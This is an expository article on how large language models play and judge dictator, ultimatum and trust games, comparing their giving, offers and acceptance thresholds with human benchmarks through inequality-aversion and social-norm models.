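# Language models as players and as judges in dictator, ultimatum and trust games

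## The three games and the questions put to a model

The dictator game, the ultimatum game and the trust game are short experiments in which two people divide a sum of money. Economists use them to measure generosity, fairness and reciprocity, because in each game a player who cares only about money has an obvious best move and most people do something else. Since about 2023, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some want to know whether a model can stand in for human subjects, who are slower and cost more. Others expect people to let models make decisions about money, and want to know how the models will behave.

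Many models give away a good part of the money, and there are two rival explanations. The learned-norm hypothesis is that a model may apply a fairness rule absorbed from the human writing it was trained on, in which even splits often count as fair. The helpful-default hypothesis is that the later training that turns a model into a polite assistant may make accommodating answers, such as giving money away, habitual. Both predict that a model with $100 will give some of it away, so the amount alone does little to show which is right. They differ on finer details, such as whether the giving stops at half.

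### The rules, and how people play

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives $100 and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. The giving share is the percentage that goes to the second player, so a dictator who gives $30 has a giving share of 30%. A purely self-interested dictator gives nothing. Recipients cannot retaliate, so fear of reprisal cannot explain why dictators give, and experimenters therefore treat the game as a fairly clean measure of generosity.

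Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator experiments found that dictators gave an average of about 28% of the sum they had to divide. Individual choices vary widely, though. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) describes one experiment in which about 20% of dictators gave nothing, about 20% gave exactly half and the rest fell in between, and another in which about 40% gave nothing and about 40% gave half. Almost no one gave more than half in either. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an atlas of replications, a 2014 re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann confirmed Engel's results with one important exception. Engel had found no significant effect from letting dictators take money from the other player as well as give it, but the re-analysis found one.

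The ultimatum game gives the second player a veto. A proposer offers some part of the $100, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts an offer of $20, the proposer keeps $80; if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A self-interested responder accepts any positive sum, since even $1 is better than nothing. A self-interested proposer who foresees this offers the smallest sum possible.

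Human proposers and responders both depart from this. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4% and a mean rejection rate of 16.2%. The rejection rate is low only because most proposers avoid offers that responders would refuse. In the studies that Fehr and Schmidt tabulate, roughly 60 to 80% of offers are between 40% and 50% of the sum, only about 3% are below 20%, and responders frequently reject the low ones. Hyper-fair offers, which give the responder more than half, are almost absent. Average offers vary somewhat between places. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite averages of 26% among participants in Peru and 51% among a small group in Japan.

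Experimenters collect the responder's decision in the ultimatum game in two ways. Some show the responder an actual offer and record whether they accept it. Others ask in advance for the responder's minimum acceptable offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that under the second method responders are less willing to accept an offer and proposers offer more. Comparing a model's stated minimum with human rejections of actual offers therefore compares two slightly different measures.

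The veto also makes an ultimatum offer harder to interpret than a dictator's gift. A proposer who offers $45 may be generous or afraid of ending up with nothing. Researchers usually address this by running both games and comparing the offers, since a player who understands the threat of rejection should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game.

In the trust game, the first player, the trustor, starts with $100 and may send any part of it to the second, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the trustor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. For example, if the trustor sends $50, the trustee receives $150. If the trustee then returns $60, the trustor ends with $110 and the trustee with $90. The trustor breaks even if the trustee returns one third of the tripled sum, and loses money if the trustee returns less. A self-interested trustee returns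 nothing, so a trustor who expects this sends nothing, and the players miss out on the extra $200 that sending all $100 would have created.

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the original experiment in 1995, in which each trustor received $10. Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021) reports that 30 of the 32 trustors sent something, and that the average was $5.16. Later experiments found a similar pattern. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* describes intermediate levels of trust and repayment around the world, even where the players will never meet again.

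These figures vary considerably with the set-up. In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the sum sent depends significantly on whether the experimenter pays everyone or only a random selection, and on whether the trustor faces a simulated partner. The amount trustees return depends significantly on the multiplier. The finding about simulated partners complicates research on models, because the "other player" in a prompt very often does not exist.

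### What a dislike of inequality predicts

The best-known attempt to account for such behaviour with a single formula is that of Fehr and Schmidt. They assume that some people have an aversion to inequality, which means that unequal payoffs count as a cost to them in either direction. For two players the formula is:

U = own payoff − α × (amount by which one is behind) − β × (amount by which one is ahead)

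Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time, because a player can't be both behind and ahead. The number α measures how much it hurts to have less than the other player, and β how much it hurts to have more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also assume that β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1, a player would throw away a dollar to reduce a lead by a dollar, which they consider very implausible. A purely selfish player has α = β = 0.

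Take a dictator with $100 who gives g dollars, where g is at most 50. The dictator keeps 100 − g and is ahead by 100 − 2g, so

U = (100 − g) − β(100 − 2g) = 100(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

Each dollar given costs the dictator a dollar and shrinks the lead by two. If β exceeds 0.5, the dictator's utility rises with g until the split is even, so the dictator gives half. If β is below 0.5, utility falls with g, and the dictator gives nothing. With β = 0.6, keeping everything is worth 100 − 60 = 40 and an even split is worth 50, so the dictator splits. With β = 0.3, keeping everything is worth 70, so the dictator keeps it. At exactly 0.5, the dictator is indifferent between all gifts up to half. Giving more than half costs the dictator money and puts them behind, so it is never optimal for any values of α and β that the theory allows.

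Fehr and Schmidt admit that their linear formula fits the dictator data poorly. Many people give 10%, 20% or 30%, which the formula rules out unless the dictator is indifferent between keeping and giving. They suggest making the discomfort of being ahead grow faster than the lead itself, so that a dictator may give only until the remaining lead is tolerable. Even then, a dictator would not give more than half.

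For the responder in an ultimatum game, α does the work. An offer of s dollars below 50 leaves the responder behind by 100 − 2s, so acceptance is worth s − α(100 − 2s), while rejection leaves both players with nothing and is worth zero. The responder therefore rejects any share below

α / (1 + 2α)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/2, or 25%. An offer of $20 is worth 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10 to the responder, who rejects it, while $30 is worth 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10 and is accepted. The threshold rises to a third at α = 1 and 44% at α = 4, but it never reaches one half, so the responder always accepts an even split.

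The risk that some responders will reject a low offer is enough to make a selfish proposer offer more. To fit the ultimatum data, Fehr and Schmidt suppose that 30% of responders have α = 0, 30% have α = 0.5, 30% have α = 1 and 10% have α = 4. Consider a completely selfish proposer who knows these proportions but not which kind of responder they face. An offer of $25 is accepted by 60% of responders and earns the proposer 0.6 × $75 = $45 on average. An offer of a third is accepted by 90% and earns 0.9 × $66.67 = $60. An offer of four ninths is accepted by everyone and earns $55.56. The selfish proposer therefore offers a third, so a model's offer of 33% in the ultimatum game is no evidence of kindness until we also know what the model does as a dictator.

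The same arithmetic produces what looks like gratitude in the trust game. Suppose the trustee starts with nothing. If the trustor sends $50, the trustee has $150 and the trustor has $50, so a trustee whose β exceeds 0.5 returns $50 to bring both to $100. If the trustor sends the whole $100, the same trustee returns $150. If the trustor sends only $25, both already have $75 and the trustee returns nothing. Repayment rises with the amount sent even though the formula has no term for kindness or good intentions, so a model whose repayments follow this pattern need not be rewarding trust itself.

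### Asking a model to play, to judge or to advise

A researcher can bring any of these games to a model with three kinds of prompt. A player question asks the model to make the choice itself:

> You have received $100. You may give any part of it to another player, whom you will never meet and who has no say. Reply only with the number of dollars you give.

In a judge question the model has no money of its own at stake. It says how fair or appropriate somebody's choice is, or what a fair player should do:

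> Player A has received $100 and gives $20 of it to player B, who has no say. Is this very socially inappropriate, somewhat socially inappropriate, somewhat socially appropriate or very socially appropriate?

An adviser question makes the human user the player:

> I have received $100 in an experiment and can pass any part of it to a stranger. How much should I give?

The adviser question is a useful check on the helpful default because it changes whom the model would be trying to please. In the player question, the only person to please within the game is the other player, which means giving. In the adviser question, it is the user, who gains by keeping the money. If the habit of being obliging drives the generosity, the advice should be less generous than the model's own play. If the model applies a learned rule of equal division, it should recommend roughly what it would do itself.

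Delegation resembles advice, except that the model makes the decision for the user. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked people in Britain to rate how appropriate each way of splitting £10 in a dictator game was, and told half of them that the dictator had delegated the choice to a language model. The raters judged the model's splits less appropriate overall than the same splits by a human, although their most common answers did not change. People therefore do not seem to judge a model more leniently because it is a machine.

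The scale in the sample judge question comes from Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, whose method is now the standard way to measure what people think one ought to do in such a game. Participants read a description of a dictator with $10 and rate all eleven possible gifts, from $0 to $10, on the four-point scale. They do not play. The experimenters then pick one gift at random and pay a bonus ($5 or $10, depending on the site) to each participant whose rating of it matches the most common rating in the session. The bonus gives participants a reason to report what they think others regard as appropriate, and to leave their private tastes aside. Krupka and Weber score the four answers as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and the average is the norm rating of that gift. The 107 people who rated the ordinary dictator game produced these figures:

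| Gift out of $10 | Norm rating | Most common answer (share of raters) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −0.80 | very inappropriate (82%) |
| $1 | −0.64 | very inappropriate (61%) |
| $2 | −0.44 | somewhat inappropriate (51%) |
| $3 | −0.16 | somewhat inappropriate (62%) |
| $4 | 0.14 | somewhat appropriate (61%) |
| $5 | 0.87 | very appropriate (83%) |
| $6 | 0.57 | somewhat appropriate (50%) |
| $7 | 0.42 | somewhat appropriate (39%) |
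| $8 | 0.32 | very appropriate (40%) |
| $9 | 0.22 | very appropriate (40%) |
| $10 | 0.18 | very appropriate (43%) |

Ratings peak sharply at the even split and fall steeply for stingier splits. They fall more slowly for more generous ones, where raters no longer agree: 43% called giving away the whole $10 very appropriate, while 26% called it very inappropriate. Krupka and Weber suggest that people may consider it improper to be too generous, as with a gift that is too expensive.

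They put the ratings into their own formula, in which a player's satisfaction is the value of the money plus γ times the norm rating of the action, and γ measures how much the player cares about following the norm. If money is counted at face value, a dictator who keeps all $10 instead of splitting it evenly gains $5 but loses 1.67 rating points, so the even split is the better choice when a point is worth more than about $3 to the dictator. Giving more than half leaves the dictator with less money and a lower rating than the even split.

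The formula differs from Fehr and Schmidt's because norms apply to actions, while inequality aversion depends only on the final payoffs. In a second version of the game, both players began with $5 and the dictator could give or take money. Leaving the other player with $2 now meant taking $3, and the rating of that choice dropped from −0.44 to −0.67. Inequality aversion can't explain the drop because the final payoffs were the same in both versions.

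Under both formulas, a player has no reason to give more than half, and this shared point is at least as useful for assessing the two hypotheses about models. A model that gives 50% may well be applying the human norm, but one that gives 70% has exceeded it, and something else, perhaps an obliging manner, must explain the excess.

Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and people with no stake, and found them stable across the three groups, even though dictators have an interest in calling small gifts acceptable. In people, the role therefore seems to change what they do far more than what they think appropriate. Studies of people usually give the two tasks to different groups. Serdarevic and Tjøtta (2022), in *Applying Adam Smith's Theory of Moral Sentiments to elicited social norms*,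 assigned half of a representative sample to rate the dictator's options and the other half to play. A model can do both in separate conversations with no memory of the first, so it is easy to test for a player–judge gap, a difference between what the model chooses and what it endorses in the same game.

### Kinds of model, and money that does not exist

The answers depend on the type of model. A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text and may respond to a question with more questions, so the researcher has to write a passage that the choice would naturally complete, such as "She had $100 and decided to give the stranger $". An aligned model is a base model trained further, on instructions and on feedback from humans or other AI systems, to behave as an assistant. Nearly all the models that the public uses are aligned. A reasoning model has also learned to write out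 a long chain of thought before it answers, and in an ultimatum game that chain may include an estimate of what the responder will accept. These distinctions matter to the main question because a learned norm should already be present in the base model, whereas a helpful default should appear only with assistant training.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) report a typical experiment in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They adapted the instructions from an earlier study with villagers in Northeast India and told each of ten models to return only a number. Because a model's output is partly random, the same prompt can yield $50 one time and $30 the next, so they asked each model 150 times in every condition and compared the averages. The 150 answers all come from the same model, so their spread does not correspond to the variation among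 150 people.

The villagers played for real rupees, and the largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues gave the models only a sentence naming a sum, so they could add a stake ten times larger than the highest in the original study without worrying about their budget. Nearly all experiments on models likewise involve no real payment, whether or not one could mean anything to a model. Most of the human benchmarks come from games played for cash. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded every study in which people divided hypothetical money, a rule that would also exclude almost every game a language model has played.

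## How much models give as dictators and proposers

Early studies found that language models share money roughly as people do, but more evenly. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) proposed that economists treat a model as a simulated person, a "Homo silicus", by giving it money, information and preferences and then observing its choices. They reran several well-known experiments, including Charness and Rabin's (2002) choices between two ways of dividing a sum, and got qualitatively similar results. Brookins and DeBacker (2023) had GPT-3.5 play the dictator game and found that it split the money more fairly than human dictators do. Mei and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT with tens of thousands of people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), which reviews this work, describes GPT-4 as close to the human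 distributions in games of trust, fairness and cooperation, but more altruistic.

A model can be fair on average without varying as a group of people does. In a smaller study, *Prompting Fairness*, Henry (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo divide $100 as the dictator in 70 rounds, and it gave exactly $50 in 56 of them. The exceptions all came after Henry had given the model an invented job and told it that the recipient was needy or a millionaire. Without these details it always gave $50, whereas human dictators vary widely.

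### One number, repeated

Averages don't show this difference. Suppose that, of 100 human dictators with $100 each, 40 give nothing, 20 give $25 and 40 give $50, which is close to the result of an experiment Fehr and Schmidt describe. The average gift is $25. A model that gives $25 every time matches that average but behaves like only 20 of the 100 people.

Researchers therefore compare whole distributions, often with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change, in dollars, that would turn the model's set of answers into the human set. The distance is $20 for the model that always gives $25, because 80 of every 100 answers have to move by $25. It is $25 for a model that always gives $50, but only $5 for a model that gives nothing half the time and $50 the other half.

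Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, used this measure on 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which came out in July 2026. Their human data come from MobLab, an online platform for economic games, and are the same records that Mei and colleagues used. The prompt calls the model a player in an economics game, describes a $100 dictator game and asks how it would like to divide the money. It assigns no character and does not ask for an imitation of people. A selection of the results follows, with lower numbers meaning a closer match:

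| Model | Distance as dictator | Distance as ultimatum proposer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.7 | 8.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.1 | 14.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.8 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.8 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.8 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.8 | 16.5 |
| Centaur 70B | 26.2 | 4.8 |

All nine commercial models in the benchmark, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have a dictator distance of 25.8. They would be unlikely to agree to one decimal place unless they all gave the same amount almost every time. That amount is almost certainly $50, because GPT and Claude models often split evenly as dictators in other experiments. The distance alone can't prove this, since a model that always kept everything would have about the same distance (also 25 in the example above).

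Models are mostly closer to human proposers than to human dictators because most human proposers offer between 40% and 50%, so a model that repeats one number in that range is close to most of them. Training on human behaviour also helps in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game. Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, comes close to human proposers but is slightly further from human dictators than the commercial models are.

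The models repeat themselves even though most of the general-purpose ones can describe fairly well how much people vary. Huang and colleagues also asked each model to write out the whole distribution of human answers at once, and most general-purpose models came much closer to the real distribution this way than by playing. Averaged over the benchmark's nine game roles, the distance fell from 21.3 to 5.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 24.9 to 6.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 26.7 to 8.9 for Claude Opus 5.

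As dictators, models seem to choose the even split, the option people rated highest in Krupka and Weber's study. This is some evidence that the models follow a learned norm, but assistant training could also have taught them that an even split is the safe answer.

There is a technical reason why a preference for half can show up as half every time. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, explain it in a study of financial risk. They did not measure giving: twelve models chose between investment portfolios, and all of them turned out to be risk-averse. But the rule by which a model picks its next piece of text is the same in any task. The model computes a score u for every possible piece, and the probability of piece i is

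P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

where τ, the temperature, is a setting that the researcher can often change. At τ = 1, if "50" scores 3 points above its only serious rival, the model chooses it about 95% of the time. With a lead of 7 points it does so about 99.9% of the time. A higher temperature spreads the answers out without altering a single score. The spread of a model's gifts is thus partly a matter of settings.

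Anyone can download and inspect an open-weight model, so a researcher can read these scores directly instead of asking the same question hundreds of times. Buchanan and Foster did this and found that the models ranked portfolios consistently, but the strength of a preference changed when they moved an option within the list or added a plainly worse one. If giving works the same way, the gift a model scores highest should be fairly stable unless another gift scores nearly as high. Nobody seems to have checked this for the dictator game.

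Several studies have found that more capable models become more deterministic, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) compared twelve open-weight models with published human results, including the usual averages for dictators and proposers. The models matched people only on starting points, such as the first contribution to a shared fund in a repeated game.

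### Advice, play and a disguised game

If models give half because the situation looks like sharing, they should give less when it looks like something else. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten open-weight models in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper. Their dictator game looks like the ultimatum game because the second player can accept or reject the offer. But a rejection leaves the dictator with the whole pot, so the dictator has no reason to fear one.

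A "pie game" was added as a check. One player divides the pot and the other chooses which part to take, so even a selfish player should divide it evenly. The models nearly always came close to an even split. The check is rather weak, since a model that halves every pot whatever the rules would also pass.

Cook and colleagues described the dictator game in three ways. One prompt asks the model to advise the dictator, "Player A". Another tells the story of Players A and B and then asks the model to take the part of A. The remaining one addresses the model as "you", and in the version that they print, the recipient is the user: the model must choose how much of the pot "to offer to me". Each model answered 120 times, with pots of different sizes. The estimated giving shares, in per cent, were:

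| Model | Advising Player A | Playing A against B | Playing against the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 45 | 46 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 44 | 16 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 51 | 29 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 44 | 36 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 47 | 34 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 45 | 54 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 54 | 51 |

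Most of the models favoured a nearly even split when they played, and the size of the pot made no meaningful difference. A few averages were slightly above half, and other experiments have produced much larger hyper-fair offers. The two Mistral Small models and Llama 4 Scout advised Player A to keep nearly everything but gave away about half when they played A themselves, as the helpful default predicts. OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 recommended giving about as much as they gave themselves, which fits the learned norm better.

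The results in the last column, where the user is the recipient, don't all fit the helpful default, though. A model that gives in order to please should give the user more than it would give an imaginary Player B. Llama 4 Maverick did, but both Mistral Small models offered the user much less, 16% instead of 44% in one case. Simple eagerness to please the user can't explain their generosity, even though it seemed to explain their advice.

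In Cook and colleagues' plots, several models' answers cluster near zero and near half, which looks very much like the human pattern. The resemblance is superficial because much of the models' split comes from answering near zero to one of the three prompts and near half to another. Human dictators differ among themselves even when they all read the same instructions.

The models' stated reasons suggest that some of them confused this game with the ultimatum game. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% by saying that offers of 40 to 50% "are commonly accepted". Gemma 3, which always offered zero or close to it, said it was betting that the other player would "accept something rather than nothing". Both arguments fit the ultimatum game, but in this version of the dictator game the dictator gives up money only if the other player accepts. The prompt kept the words "accept" and "reject", which probably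 led models to recall the more famous game. Some of their apparent generosity may therefore have been meant to avoid a rejection that would have cost them nothing.

Cook and colleagues then fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the answers to estimate β, the weight each model gives to being ahead. They report β as a logarithm. Converted back, it is about 1.5 for Phi 4 and 3.7 for OLMo 2, with most of the other models in between. Llama 4 Maverick is the exception at 0.17, and Gemma 3 has no estimate because its answers never varied. For people, they cite averages of roughly 0.4 and 0.5 for the formula's two penalties. They conclude that nearly all the models are more averse to inequality than human subjects are.

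That conclusion is right in direction, but the numbers shouldn't be taken literally. Any β above 1 implies that a player would throw money away just to reduce its lead over the other player. Fehr and Schmidt ruled this out, and nobody gave these models that option. A dictator who always gives exactly half fits any β above 0.5. Estimates above 0.5 depend on how the answers scatter around half, so they measure how consistently a model gives half more than how much it would sacrifice for equality.

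In the disguised version of the game, a currency trader holds a position worth $100,000 and may offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount of p. If the buyer accepts, the trader receives (1 − p) × $100,000, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the market rate for the full $100,000. The trader's payoffs are the same as the dictator's, and the best discount is zero. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount in the currency versions. The other models generally moved toward zero as the disguises became more anonymous and less like sharing out a sum.

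Cook and colleagues call this apparent fairness fragile, and they suggest that the disguise works partly because it stops the models from recalling the literature on dictator games. But a person with ordinary views about fairness would also choose zero, because people don't generally think a trader owes a bank a discount. In Krupka and Weber's account, norms apply to actions, and selling currency is a different action from sharing a windfall. The result is therefore evidence against a fixed distaste for unequal payoffs, as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, but it is compatible with a learned norm that applies only where the situation calls for sharing.

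### Separating generosity from strategy

One can think of an ultimatum offer as what the proposer would have given anyway plus what the proposer adds to avoid a rejection. Subtracting the dictator gift from the offer gives an estimate of the added part. By the usual averages, people add about 12 points. A purely selfish proposer would give nothing as dictator, so the whole offer is added to avoid a rejection.

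A difference of zero between the ultimatum offer and the dictator gift is ambiguous. A player who always splits evenly gives 50% in both games but may still understand the threat of rejection, since an even split is already safe. A negative difference is much harder to explain, because neither kindness nor fear of rejection is a reason to offer less to someone who can refuse.

Polachek and colleagues found negative differences in half of their models. They ran both games at five stakes, from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and collected about 300 answers from most models at each stake. The following percentages are averages over the five stakes, and the differences come from the unrounded figures:

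| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 3 | 19 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 37 | +15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34 | 45 | +11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 25 | +10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41 | 37 | −4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 35 | −11 |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 22 | −26 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35 | 5 | −30 |

(The version identifiers in the paper's appendix point to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 for the models it calls Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1, so those two names are uncertain.)

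The subtraction changes how generous some of these models look. Opus 4.1 offers 19% as proposer, the same as the average human proposer in the original study, but gives almost nothing as dictator, when the other player has no veto. GPT-5.1 still gives a third as dictator. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gives nothing, and other reasoning models also tend to give less. Sonnet 4.5 often repeats the same number. It gave exactly half in all 300 dictator answers at each of three of the five stakes, and exactly 20% in all 300 at a fourth.

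Polachek and colleagues infer that the five models with negative differences don't grasp the strategic side of the ultimatum game, but the instructions could also explain the differences. The original experimenters in India wanted to provoke low offers, so they told proposers that a responder who cares about money should accept any positive sum and that the smallest offer therefore earns the most. Polachek and colleagues kept this passage in the ultimatum prompt and put a shorter hint in the dictator prompt. Models are trained to follow instructions, and GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 may have treated the longer argument as a stronger recommendation. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought comes close to this explanation. It includes the remark that "the instructions here are pushing towards the rational choice" and considers whether the experiment was a test of obedience to that advice.

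The same passage explains why the human benchmark in this study is so low. The villagers offered 19% on average, about half the usual human average of 40%. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5) offered more than the villagers at every stake the villagers had faced. Two (Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) always offered less, and the other four sometimes offered more and sometimes less. Only GPT-5.1 would count as more generous than people if the benchmark were 40%.

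Another experiment also suggests that the instructions matter a great deal. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. In the ultimatum games, Anthropic's models offered between 40% and 50%, far more than the 19% that Opus 4.1 offered under the Indian instructions. OpenAI's newest models offered less than Anthropic's.

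Affonso also found that the models that cooperated most often in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain by betraying the other, did not demand any less when they bargained over a sum. A model's behaviour as a dictator or proposer is therefore poor evidence that it is generally kind.

### Larger sums, prior wealth and a reminder to be human

Polachek and colleagues varied three further things, and the models mostly did not respond as people did. The villagers' offers fell as the stakes rose, from 24% of 20 rupees to 12% of 20,000, although only 24 proposers faced the largest sum. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell steadily, and they started at 6%. The other models' offers were flat or erratic. Opus 4.1 offered 23% of 20 rupees, 37% of 200 and 8% of 2,000. As a dictator, GPT-5.1 gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. A fairness rule or a habit of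 obliging seems unlikely to produce this pattern.

In half of the prompts, the model was also told that it already owned 493 rupees. The villagers' prior earnings had no significant effect on their offers, but nine of the ten models offered less when they were richer, by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 and 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. If the model assumes that the responder has no such savings, inequality aversion should make it offer more, because it starts out ahead. The drop is also hard to reconcile with a helpful default, because a richer player can better afford to give.

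Every prompt opened with a request to respond "as if you are human". In the last variation, Polachek and colleagues repeated this request just before the answer in the ultimatum prompt. The repetition raised the offers of Kimi K1.5 by 30 percentage points, those of Opus 4.1 by 21 and those of GPT-4 by 15. GPT-5.1's offers did not change, and Sonnet 4.5's fell to exactly 30% in all 1,500 answers. Wording changes that don't hint at answering like a human can also affect a model's choices.

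The reminder seems to have prompted a particular idea of how humans behave. With it, the fitted equations put offers from Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 at between 40% and 46% of a 2,000-rupee stake when the models had no prior wealth. That is about what proposers offer in the published literature. DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought referred to the same literature, noting that real proposers tend to offer 30 to 40% and that people often reject offers below 20%. So these models can draw on a human norm, but the default prompt doesn't always elicit it. That norm matches the published literature more closely than it matches the villagers who had actually read these instructions, who offered 14% of 2,000 rupees.

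## How models answer offers and repay trust

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o gives away half of its money as a dictator but will accept $1 out of $100 as a responder in the ultimatum game. Both results occurred in all 100 runs. A model that is generous evidently need not insist on generosity from others, so the second player's decisions in each game have to be studied separately.

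### Generous models that demand very little

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 100 valid answers from each model in each role and compared them with the MobLab players whom Mei and colleagues had studied. The responder saw no actual offer and instead named the smallest amount it would accept, from $0 to $100. The models differed from people as follows:

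| Model | Gift as dictator | Offer as proposer | Minimum as responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | higher (always $50) | not higher | lower (always $1) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | higher | not higher | not lower |
| Qwen2.5 7B | higher | higher | lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not higher | not higher | lower |

GPT-4o and Qwen therefore give more than people and also demand less. DeepSeek only gives more, and Llama only demands less.

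Some human populations also demand less than MobLab players do. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) summarises ultimatum games from small societies, where rejection rates vary widely. The Tsimané of Bolivia rejected no offers, even low ones. The Hadza of Tanzania rejected 24% of all offers and 43% of those worth a fifth of the sum or less.

Wang and colleagues have evidence that the models don't simply choose erratically. In another task, each model divided 100 points between itself and another player 25 times, while the exchange rate between points and money kept changing. A standard index measures how well the choices fit a single stable preference, with 1 as a perfect fit. The models scored between 0.968 (Llama) and 0.999 (DeepSeek), while people in comparable experiments average between 0.860 and 0.967. The models are therefore very consistent as givers, and the conflict appears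 only when they change roles.

Assigning a model a character also changes the responder's minimum more easily than any other answer. When Wang and colleagues gave the models various ages, sexes, ethnicities, levels of education and occupations, the responder's answer changed significantly in 52% of the comparisons, but contributions to a shared fund did so in only 12.5%. Making the models pick from a list of 21 amounts also changed their answers significantly, in 55% of cases across all the games. The list went up in steps of $5, so GPT-4o's usual $1 was not on it.

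GPT-4o nevertheless passed what Wang and colleagues call a Turing test in every game. The test repeatedly draws one answer from the model and one from a random person, then compares how common each answer is among people. A model passes if its answer is at least as common as the person's in more than half of the draws. A model that repeats one popular number can therefore pass without showing any of the variety found in people. GPT-4o's pass implies that a minimum of about $1 is fairly common among MobLab players, even though their average is higher.

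### What a one-dollar minimum implies

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder rejects any share below t = α / (1 + 2α), where α measures how much it hurts to be behind. Solving for α gives the value that a stated minimum implies:

α = t / (1 − 2t)

A minimum acceptable offer of $10 out of $100 implies an α of 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. A minimum of $25 implies an α of 0.5, and a minimum of $40 implies an α of 2. As the minimum approaches $50, α grows without limit.

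GPT-4o's minimum of $1 implies an α of 0.01/0.98, or about 0.01, so being a dollar behind the other player would lower its utility about as much as losing a cent. This is an upper limit, because a completely selfish responder limited to whole dollars could also give a minimum of $1.

GPT-4o's gifts, however, imply that it should refuse anything below $25. A dictator who gives half must have a β, the dislike of being ahead, of at least 0.5. In the formula β is never larger than α, so α should also be at least 0.5. To fit both its gifts and its responses to offers, β would have to be about 50 times as large as α. Such a player would hardly mind inequality when it is the poorer one, so "aversion to inequality" describes its preference poorly.

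A concern for whoever has less fits better. Charness and Rabin proposed a formula in which a player can put some weight on the other's payoff even when the other is richer. Suppose this weight is 0.6 when the player is ahead and 0.1 when it is behind, with the rest on its own payoff. As a dictator, the player values keeping all $100 at 40, an even split at 50 and giving away $60 at 42, so it gives half. As a responder, the same player values accepting an offer of $1 at 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.8 and rejecting it at 0, so it accepts.

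But this player would also accept $0, because accepting costs it nothing and gives the proposer $100. A responder that only wanted to oblige would accept $0 too. GPT-4o could have answered $0 but never did. One dollar is the game-theory answer for a purely self-interested responder. GPT-4o may be drawing on writing about fairness when asked about sharing and on textbooks when asked for a minimum. Or $1 may just be the smallest number that looks like a proper answer.

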